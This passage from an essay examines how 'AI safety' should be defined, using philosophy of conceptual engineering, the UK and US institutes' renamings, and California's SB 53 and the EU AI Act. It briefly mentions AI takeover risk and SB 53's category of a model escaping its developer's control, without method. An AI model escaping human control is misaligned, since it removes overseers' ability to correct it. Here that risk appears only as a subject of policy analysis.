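Others share a goal but disagree about the facts. Imagine two donors who both want to prevent as many deaths as possible over the next ten years, and who both expect ordinary failures of AI systems to kill 100,000 people in that time. One, an optimist, puts the chance that AI will kill all eight billion people at one in a million, which comes to 8,000 expected deaths. The other, a pessimist, puts it at one in a thousand, which comes to eight million. The optimist will probably pay for tests of hospital software, and the pessimist for research on AI takeover. Better evidence about the probability could bring the donors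 together, even though they seem to have different values, but it couldn't do the same for the two researchers.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. If a translation program puts a thousand translators out of work, some will call that a harm from AI and others the normal effect of cheaper translation. Both groups could accept the harm-based definition and still disagree about whether research on saving the translators' jobs is AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that safety researchers mostly take the harm for granted, which is reasonable for a poisoning but not for every effect of AI that someone objects to.

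Finally, people may be judging different things. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines AI safety as a property of an AI system, whereas the harm-based definition is about research projects. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, argues that people can design safety only into whole systems, not into a model alone, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For example, doctors use speech-to-text software to write up consultations, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* cites research that found made-up treatments in the resulting records. If two hospitals use the same software but only one has a nurse check every transcript, people will reach different verdicts on the two if they judge the hospitals, but not if they judge the model.

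A single dispute can involve several of these differences. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The Blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem, while the bill was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang points out that a model could be safe by either standard and unsafe by the other. But we can't tell from the two texts alone whether their drafters had different ends, different estimates of the risks or just different jobs.

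### A scoring example

Suppose a foundation scores a broad and a narrow definition of AI safety out of 10 on each criterion. The scores are invented. The broad definition gets 7 for accuracy, because it keeps more of the clear cases, but only 4 for fit, because reviewers find it hard to decide what counts as harm. The narrow one gets 5 for accuracy and 7 for fit. Their scores for usefulness depend on the goal:

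| Goal | Definition | Accuracy | Usefulness | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Less harm of every kind | Broad | 7 | 8 | 4 | **19** |
| | Narrow | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Broad | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| | Narrow | 5 | 8 | 7 | **20** |

The broad definition scores higher if the goal is to reduce harm of every kind, and the narrow one scores higher if the goal is to avoid catastrophe. Many people care about both. If someone gives a share *p* of the weight to avoiding catastrophe and the rest to reducing harm of every kind, the broad definition scores 19 − 3*p* and the narrow one 17 + 3*p*, so the narrow definition scores higher when *p* is more than a third.

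Agreement on the goal wouldn't be enough either. Suppose all the trustees want less harm of every kind, but one of them has spent a year dealing with appeals from rejected applicants and thinks that fit should count double. The narrow definition then wins by 24 to 23. In general, if fit has weight *w* and the other criteria have weight 1, the totals are

broad: 15 + 4*w*; narrow: 10 + 7*w*.

These are equal when *w* = 5/3. The trustees can't avoid the problem by refusing to set weights, because simply adding up the scores gives accuracy and fit equal weight, and nobody has a good reason for weighting them equally.

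Scoring can still rule out bad definitions. One that got 4 for accuracy, 4 for usefulness under either goal and 3 for fit would score below both of the others whatever the weights. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is similar. If their definition is better for both of their purposes, they don't have to decide how to weigh explanation against preventing harm. But a critic can add ease of application as a third purpose and perhaps get a different winner.

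### The regress

If the trustees try to settle the goal first, those who prefer the narrow definition will mostly say that the goal is to avoid catastrophe, and those who prefer the broad one will say that it is to reduce every kind of harm. If someone proposes a principle for choosing between the goals, the others will want a reason to accept it, and that reason will depend on some further view about what matters. The trustees therefore have to resolve much the same dispute before they can use conceptual engineering to settle the definition.

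In *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics*, McPherson and Plunkett (2022) compare this problem to checking a ruler against itself. People must use some standard to evaluate their own standards. Using one they reject would be silly, but using one they accept seems circular. McPherson and Plunkett are cautiously optimistic, because they think people may be entitled to some basic trust in their own standards, much as they are entitled to trust their ability to form beliefs. This could reassure a single trustee, but it is less help when two trustees trust different standards.

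### Are they only arguing about a word?

The trustees may not really disagree. When one says the hiring study is AI safety research and another says it isn't, both could be right if they mean different things by "AI safety".

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) explains how people can mean different things by a word and still disagree. Its example is a debate that the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Everyone knew how fast Secretariat had run. Some speakers used "athlete" for animals as well as people, and others used it only for people, so each side said something true in its own sense. But each side was also recommending its own use of the word, and the recommendations were incompatible. Plunkett and Sundell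 call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

They think such disputes are common and often worthwhile, because what people call something affects what they do. Two cooks who have tasted the same chilli may argue about whether it is "spicy", because if they agree to call it that, they will probably stop adding chillies. Similarly, once a foundation agrees to call a project AI safety research, it can fund the project. The foundation's trustees could give each concept of AI safety its own name, but they would still have to decide which one the AI safety programme covers.

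In another example, a couple argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car together. Plunkett and Sundell use it to separate what a dispute is about from people's reasons for having it. The couple could instead skip the general question and test-drive a Subaru. Similarly, the trustees could sometimes decide how much to give the hiring team without deciding what to call its work.

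Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. That seems right about AI safety. Two trustees could adopt the same definition and still disagree about whether discrimination matters more than a small risk of extinction, or they could argue over the definition only because they want their forms to match. Plunkett and Sundell show that an argument about a word can be a real disagreement, but people need other evidence to find out what the disagreement is about.

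Plunkett and Sundell discuss a more serious case, the definition of torture. They imagine one speaker who follows the United Nations in counting severe physical or mental suffering, and another who follows the US Justice Department's former practice of requiring pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important body function. The first definition covers waterboarding and the second, as its user applies it, does not. McPherson and Plunkett use a similar example to argue against the hope that questions about concepts are easier than the questions they replace. To choose a definition of torture, people have to ask what rights prisoners have and how institutions should protect them. They would need the same arguments to decide which treatment of prisoners is wrong.

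Trustees who stop asking what AI safety is and start asking what they ought to count as AI safety will probably still have to argue about how likely an AI takeover is and how bad discrimination is. The change may still help them, because they can no longer pretend that a dictionary can settle the question.

McPherson and Plunkett don't think these difficulties make every choice of concept hopeless. The case against using certain slurs, for instance, is clear enough without a complete theory of value. They also warn against choosing a concept just because it is easy to investigate, and compare this to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Their warning applies to a trustee who doubles the weight of fit.

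### Can such a dispute ever end?

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argues that some disputes about concepts never end, even though the people in them are reasonable. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. Each party to a dispute about democracy insists that the function it cares about is the proper or most important one, even after noticing that the word serves different functions for other parties.

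Gallie explains this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls mainly for speed and another for direction. Both learned the game by imitating the same great team of the past, which bowled with speed, direction and swerve, but they rank these qualities differently. The supporters of each team can point to real merits in its play, and there is no general principle for deciding which ranking is correct. Democracy is similar, according to Gallie, because people can differ in how they rank the power to remove a government, equal access to office and active participation in politics.

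Safety has some of the features Gallie requires of an essentially contested concept. Calling a system safe is usually praise. Safety has several parts that people can rank differently, new technology changes what safety involves, and rival groups know about each other's views.

But Gallie knew that people can also argue endlessly because one word covers two concepts, so he added two conditions to exclude such cases. The rivals must all look back to a common exemplar, like the great team, and their competition must plausibly help to maintain or develop what the exemplar achieved. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) gives the example of medical professionalism. Some doctors put more weight on autonomy and self-regulation, and others on accountability and public oversight, but both camps claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor.

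AI safety has no obvious exemplar comparable to Osler in medicine. Wang traces the concern with existential risk to early cybernetics, citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that machines might come to dominate people, but the White House's Blueprint drew on conventional safety science. If these are separate traditions, "AI safety" may be one term for two concepts, and it would be sensible to use two terms. The traditions have partly merged, since people from both now study the same language models, so Gallie's test is inconclusive. It is also hard to say whether competition between the definitions has made any AI system safer.

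Evidence still matters if AI safety is an essentially contested concept. Gallie describes a wavering supporter who changes sides after seeing another team play superbly. More committed supporters may not switch, but they can recognise the force of the performance. Suppose an experiment shows that work on hate speech has also produced the best defence against requests for bomb-making instructions. This could give a wavering supporter of the narrow definition a good reason to switch, and a committed one a reason to read more research on hate speech.

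Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would argue better, because they would see their rivals as permanently useful critics. He admitted that some might instead give up on persuasion and decide "to damn the heretics". An AI safety conference could likewise invite its critics to review papers or change its rules to keep them out.

### Stating the purpose

The simplest way to avoid the regress is to define AI safety for a stated purpose. Plunkett and Sundell point out that a biologist's definition of "fruit", which includes tomatoes, is better in a biology class, while a chef's has advantages in cooking. Similarly, a foundation set up to prevent catastrophes can use the narrow definition for its grants, and a ministry that handles complaints about AI can use the broad one, without either having to say that the other is wrong.

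This works as long as each group can act independently. But a government with money for only one AI safety institute has to give it a single remit, and people with different purposes will all want to influence that remit. Stating a purpose also doesn't justify it. McPherson and Plunkett note that most people have at some point discovered that a goal guiding their lives was confused or objectionable.

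### Looking for common ground

Another approach is to look for a definition that people with different goals can all accept. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer, Kirk-Giannini and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that groups concerned with AI have clashed over priorities and solutions, but finds that the outcomes these groups hope for overlap significantly.

In the scoring example, suppose a compromise definition scores 6 for accuracy, 6 for fit and 7 for usefulness under either goal, for a total of 19. It ties with the broad definition if the goal is less harm of every kind, and scores one point below the narrow one if the goal is avoiding catastrophe. The broad definition could fall four points short of the best score and the narrow one two, so trustees who couldn't agree on the goal would have good reason to choose the compromise.

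There may be no such definition, though. Where aims conflict, as some aims of alignment may, a definition can put them in the same field, but it can't settle which a funder should put first. People may also accept a definition only because it is vague. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) notes that when US Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk" in November 2023, many people applauded her for mentioning current harms. A funder who adopted her phrase would still have to decide which parts of the spectrum to pay for.

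Wang sees some value in this vagueness. He describes AI safety as a "boundary object", a loosely shared concept that lets communities work together without agreeing on a precise definition. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which safety seems to cover civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and much else. A loose concept probably helped people with very different concerns support the order, but it would be much less useful to a reviewer deciding whether to accept the hiring study.

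### Starting from what people need

Queloz argued that conceptual engineers must show people why they should accept a concept, and he thinks they can do this by explaining how it serves concerns people already have. For AI safety, one would begin with what people need the concept for. For example, a grants officer needs to find reviewers who understand a proposal, and a minister needs to know whom to call when hospitals report that their software is recommending dangerous doses.

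This approach lets people investigate needs without first agreeing on the field's ultimate goal. Someone could spend a month with grants officers and record every case in which a proposal went to the wrong person because of the current concept of AI safety. Trustees who disagree about extinction might still agree that these were mistakes, and they would all have some reason to favor a definition that prevented them.

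But what people need depends partly on what they are trying to do. The grants officer needs reviewers for the kinds of proposal that the foundation ought to fund, and the trustees disagree about which kinds those are. McPherson and Plunkett's point about goals applies to present concerns too, since these can also be confused or objectionable. And a concept can affect people who don't use it. If a hiring program unfairly rejects a woman, she may not need the concept of AI safety or have heard of it, but it matters to her whether someone funds the study that would expose the program.

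### Agreeing on who decides

People who can't agree on a goal may still agree on a fair way to choose one. Lazar and Nelson (2023) published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* when Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models and was preparing for its AI Safety Summit. They warned that governments and researchers were already setting priorities, and that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Their case is partly about what would reduce harm, but the question in their title is about who gets to set the terms.

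Later that year, Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that it brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, participant Rishi Bommasani said that people need to know much more about how companies develop their models before they can find the best points for the public to get involved.

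Including everyone with a stake in the decision is difficult. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* came out of a deliberately participatory process with more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy leaders. The participants concluded that the communities most affected by AI harms still had too few ways to take part. Their own process was open to a similar criticism, because they were mainly experts and practitioners.

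Even a panel that includes everyone needs a voting rule. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the definitions like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover researchers** | Catastrophic-risk | Harm-based | Engineering |
| **Auditors of hiring software** | Harm-based | Engineering | Catastrophic-risk |
| **Safety engineers** | Engineering | Catastrophic-risk | Harm-based |

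These rankings are understandable. The takeover researchers and the auditors each put last the definition that excludes their own work, and the engineers might think nobody could write standards for every kind of harm. But whichever definition is chosen, most of the panel would prefer a different one, because two-thirds prefer the catastrophic-risk definition to the harm-based one, two-thirds prefer the harm-based one to the engineering one, and two-thirds prefer the engineering one to the catastrophic-risk one.

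A majority of a panel may prefer the first of three definitions to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. If such a panel votes on two of the definitions and then compares the winner with the third, the definition that the chair keeps until last always wins. Many panels won't have these preferences. But people who know what a voting rule will produce can argue about the rule just as they argued about the goal.

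A procedure still has an advantage over more argument, because people can accept a decision they dislike if they think the people who made it had the right to and listened to the other side. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after a decision about values. A foundation could follow this advice by consulting its critics before it chooses a definition, publishing its scores and weights, and reopening the choice after three years. If the foundation rejected the hiring team, the team could then see whether the trustees doubted that its work would prevent much harm or only wanted to prevent catastrophes. The team could answer the doubt with evidence, but if the trustees only wanted to prevent catastrophes, it would do better to apply elsewhere.

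## Who can change what "AI safety" means?

Even a good definition of AI safety changes little unless people use it. Getting people to use a new definition is the last stage of conceptual engineering, called implementation, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do this deliberately. Meanwhile, governments have renamed their AI safety institutes and written definitions of dangerous AI into law.

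### Does anyone control what a word means?

Cappelen doubts that people can deliberately change what a word means because he accepts externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside its users' minds, such as how it was introduced and how it passed from speaker to speaker. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo used it for the island, others did the same, and it eventually became the island's name, though nobody had decided that it should. In *Fixing Language*, Cappelen argues that nobody has enough information about a word's history and use to predict such changes or bring them about.

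Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, develops this into a dilemma. What a speaker means by a word can differ from what the word literally means in the language. If Deutsch announces that for the next minute he will use "dog" to mean cats, his listeners will understand that "dogs purr" is a remark about cats. But he hasn't changed English, and he thinks it wouldn't change even if a large group of followers talked the same way. So conceptual engineers can easily change what they and their friends mean by a word, but this is trivial. Changing the literal meaning would matter more, but nobody knows how to do it.

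New words avoid the second problem because they have no old meaning to displace. Anyone can introduce "brollop" for a desk chair with five legs. People can also give an old word an extra technical sense, as when the law counts everyone over 18 as an adult for voting. Deutsch accepts that this works but thinks it is mostly a matter of convenience.

That seems true of "brollop" but not of "adult", because the legal definition decides who can vote. *Inferentialist conceptual engineering* (2022) argues that people have reason to care about a concept's boundaries because of what follows from applying it. For example, a proposed diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia nearly exempted the terrorist Anders Behring Breivik from punishment in Norway. A foundation's definition of AI safety research matters to the hiring team for the same reason, even if nobody outside the foundation adopts it.

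Koch replies in *There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering* that Deutsch overlooks a useful project between changing one person's usage and changing English. Conceptual engineers can persuade a group, such as the researchers in one field, to use a word in a new way. This is not trivial, because researchers who mean different things by their main terms will misunderstand one another.

Koch also thinks people can change literal meanings, though only slowly and together. He relies on a theory from Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt that a word refers to the main source of the beliefs that lead people to use it. If your friends keep telling you about dogs but call them "cats", most of the beliefs you connect with "cat" will eventually come from dogs, and "cat" will then refer to dogs when you say it. Devitt thinks the word refers partly to each animal in the meantime, while Evans seems to favour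 a sudden switch at some threshold. On either view, a large enough group can change what a word refers to by consistently using it as if the change had already happened.

Deutsch objects that nobody can be sure such a plan will work. Koch answers that the same is true of cutting carbon emissions or improving schools, and people rightly attempt those anyway. This is a good answer, but it leaves open how to persuade enough people to join in.

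Chalmers thinks this social problem is much bigger than the gap between use and meaning. If everyone applied "marriage" to same-sex couples, it would hardly matter if the word's history meant that it still referred only to unions of men and women. But he says his own attempts to get philosophers to use a word his way have failed much more often than they have succeeded. He thinks that even if only fifty people in the world worked on conceptual engineering, someone speaking at a conference that many of them attended would have only a small chance of changing what the phrase meant.

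Many people use the term "AI safety", including ministers, journalists and companies. People often leave the exact meaning of a technical term to experts, as someone who can't tell an elm from a beech relies on botanists. A journalist who tries this with "AI safety" first has to decide which experts to follow, because different experts use the term differently.

### Changing the rules for using a word

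Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, is more optimistic than Cappelen because she views language differently. She treats words as artefacts, like forks, which people make for certain purposes and which come with norms about how to use them. On this view, people change a word's meaning by changing social norms, and social scientists have studied how they do that.

She draws on work by Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier. On their account, people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it, and because they think others expect them to and may punish them if they don't. A workshop reviewer who rejects the hiring study as "not really safety" is enforcing such a norm. Researchers who have seen this happen will send similar work elsewhere, even if they privately think it counts as safety research.

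Bicchieri and Mercier name three ways to change a norm: public argument, government orders and trendsetters who start behaving differently. The change must not be too far from existing norms, and people need a workable alternative to the old norm. Cappelen concludes that even a powerful legal system can't control meaning, because the US Supreme Court treated corporations as persons but ordinary speakers still don't call a company a person. Thomasson draws on Bicchieri and Mercier to reply that this change was too far from ordinary usage to spread, though it did alter the legal standing of corporations.

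Her medical examples are closer to AI safety. Psychiatrists have an official definition of depression, but people already used the word in other ways, so psychiatrists now say "clinical depression" when they mean the official kind. "Bipolar disorder" had no everyday meaning, so they could define it much more freely. "Safety," like "depression," already has an ordinary meaning, and a specialist definition of AI safety will probably exist alongside it rather than replace it.

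Many people already give something like the harm-based definition when asked, so its supporters mainly need to change how people sort research. One argument in a journal is unlikely to do that, but a few respected workshops might if they regularly accepted papers like the hiring study, because researchers would come to expect such papers there.

### What did Britain's new name change?

The Center for AI Safety noted in 2023, in *National Institutions for AI Safety*, that the British institute had already been the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce before it became the AI Safety Institute. The institute's purpose throughout had been to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI.

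The government announced the latest name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025 in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Official pages and a summary by the trade body techUK (2024) show what happened to the main topics:

| Topic | Before the new name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical, biological and cyber misuse** | Tested in April 2024 | Kept |
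| **Systems that act on their own** | Tested in April 2024 | Kept |
| **Manipulation and harmful advice** | A stated priority in October 2024 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| **Bias** | Planned tools to check training data, January 2024 | Excluded |
| **Fraud and child sexual abuse images** | Not among the stated priorities | Gained, with a new criminal misuse team |

The institute was also to assess AI risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and run the criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also wrote that the country couldn't ignore risks that came from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. So the remit still covered the subject of the takeover paper, but no longer that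 of the hiring study.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The trade publication Computing, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, reported that the institute would no longer focus on bias and free speech. The AI Now Institute's *Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. But Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, said it had focused on security "from the start".

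The institute's earlier work mostly supports Hogarth. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes its April 2024 tests, which covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, models' safeguards and autonomous systems. None of these tests was about bias. "Security" therefore described much of the institute's work ten months before the institute put the word in its name.

But Hogarth's account leaves out the institute's work on AI's effects on society. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute, still under its old name, listed "societal impacts" as one of three priorities for its evaluations, including how far AI could manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice was safe. The institute had probably mostly narrowed its focus to severe misuse before the name changed, but the team on fraud and child abuse images was new and came with the new name.

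One could learn more by counting the institute's staff, spending and published tests by topic for each month. If work on bias shrank before February 2025 and did not drop suddenly afterwards, the new name described a change that had already happened. If the work fell sharply afterwards, the February decision probably affected it. Even a sharp fall wouldn't show that the name itself made a difference, because the government announced the new name and the new remit together.

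It would help to compare the British institute with one that kept the word "safety". Suppose that over two years the share of tests on societal impacts fell from 20% to 8% at the British institute and from 20% to 15% at the other. A shared trend could explain about 5 of the 12 percentage points the British institute lost. The name, the remit or a change of staff could each explain the remaining 7 or so.

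By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office and described its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That mission would suit an institute named for either safety or security, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the institute would now welcome a study of bias.

### The American institute

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the US institute would work with its British counterpart on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI.

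In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department asked it to evaluate demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for security weaknesses in foreign AI systems. It also told the centre to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by other governments. This last task promotes an industry, so it falls outside all three definitions of AI safety. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the previous administration's approach, so the new name probably doesn't just describe what the institute was already doing.

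Both governments kept research on weapons and cyber attacks, which people had been calling AI safety, but dropped "safety" from the name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to give "AI safety" a new meaning, which neither government tried to do.

The British case also suggests that people understood "AI safety" to cover more than severe risks. Kyle told the parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus and brought it into line with public expectations. If people had already understood the term to mean only severe risks, he would have had less need of a new name to exclude bias.

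### How laws define the harm they cover

Legislators can fix a meaning for legal purposes without persuading anyone to talk differently. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 after the governor had vetoed SB 1047, is mainly about "catastrophic risk". A risk from one of the most advanced models counts as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and the model could materially contribute to

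- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property,
- in a single incident,
- in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyber attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

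All three conditions have to hold. If a chatbot's wrong advice about doses seriously injured one patient in each of 200 hospitals, the total would be four times the threshold, but no single incident would reach it. Bad medical advice is also not on the list of qualifying model behaviors.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which have a lower threshold. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes even one death or bodily injury. But discrimination by hiring software would not count, however many people it affected. The meaning of "safety" in this law is therefore close to the catastrophic-risk definition.

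The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a casualty threshold. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on these models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

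The two definitions give different results for some simple cases:

| Case | Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | Systemic risk in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| A leading chatbot's bad advice injures one patient in each of 200 hospitals | No | Arguably |
| A specialised hiring program ranks women lower | No | No |

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't cover the hiring program, because the program isn't a general-purpose model. The Act covers it separately, by listing recruitment software among its "high-risk" uses. European legislators therefore regulated the problem in the hiring study without having to decide whether it was a problem of AI safety. In the definition of systemic risk, "safety" is one item on a list that also includes fundamental rights, so the word seems to have a fairly narrow meaning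 there too.

A threshold of 50 casualties may be reasonable for deciding which dangers a large company has to plan for, because it limits the cost of complying and gives the company a specific number to apply. It would be a poor rule for a foundation, which can pay for research on a harm long before anyone knows how many people it will affect.

A legal definition could still influence researchers. Companies that have to plan for certain harms will pay people to study them, and their frontier safety frameworks already focus on similar harms. If most jobs in AI safety involved those harms, students might learn the narrow concept without reading the law. One could check this by comparing job advertisements and papers from before and after a law took effect, though companies that expected the law might have changed their hiring early.

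### Testing concepts by experiment

Andow (2020), in *Fully experimental conceptual engineering*, argues that researchers could carry out a whole project in conceptual engineering with the methods of empirical science. They would

1. find out who is asking for a concept, who would use it and for what;
2. ask the people who raised the question whose judgment they would trust about what the concept should do, then find those people and ask them;
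3. test which concepts meet the requirements, and what gets the intended users to adopt them.

Andow imagines a group of academics who want a better concept of gender. They think that people who have suffered gender-based oppression know best what the concept should do, and those people say it should help correct structural injustice. The academics then study how different ways of thinking about gender affect injustice, first in small trials and perhaps later in large social programmes.

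One objection is that this only passes the armchair philosophy to someone else. Andow replies that philosophers have no special authority over what matters in a concept, so they should ask people who are better placed to judge. That is reasonable, but the second step is difficult for AI safety. Trustees who worry about extinction might trust researchers who study takeover, while others might trust job applicants rejected by biased software. Andow expects such conflicts and suggests developing a concept for each group. Later tests might show, for instance, that the intended users refuse to adopt one of these concepts.

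That would be a good reason not to rely on the rejected concept, but it wouldn't show that the other one was better. People might adopt a definition of AI safety because it was easy to apply or suited their employers. Andow describes a disagreement about this between Mark Pinder, who counts adoption by researchers as one way for a concept to be fruitful, and Koch, who allows only that it may sometimes be a sign of fruitfulness. Koch's view seems more plausible, since a company could pay its own researchers to adopt a bad definition.

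Experiments are better suited to the third step. A foundation could randomly assign each reviewer the harm-based definition, the catastrophic-risk definition or no definition, and have them all sort the same forty abstracts. Six months later, it could ask them to sort forty more without reminding them of the definitions. If the reviewers given the harm-based definition still accepted more work on bias as AI safety than the others, the definition's effect on how they sorted research would have lasted at least six months.

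A similar experiment could isolate the effect of a name, which the records of the British institute can't do. Researchers could send 400 computer scientists an identical call for proposals, half of them from an "AI Safety Institute" and half from an "AI Security Institute", and ask what project each would propose. Suppose 60 of the first 200 proposed work on bias, but only 40 of the second 200. The shares would be 30% and 20%, and the standard error of the difference would be

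√(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) ≈ 0.043.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 2 to 18 percentage points. Since the calls were otherwise identical, the name would be the likely cause. People's answers to an imaginary call might not match what they would do with real money at stake, so a funder with two similar rounds of grants could run the same test with real applications.
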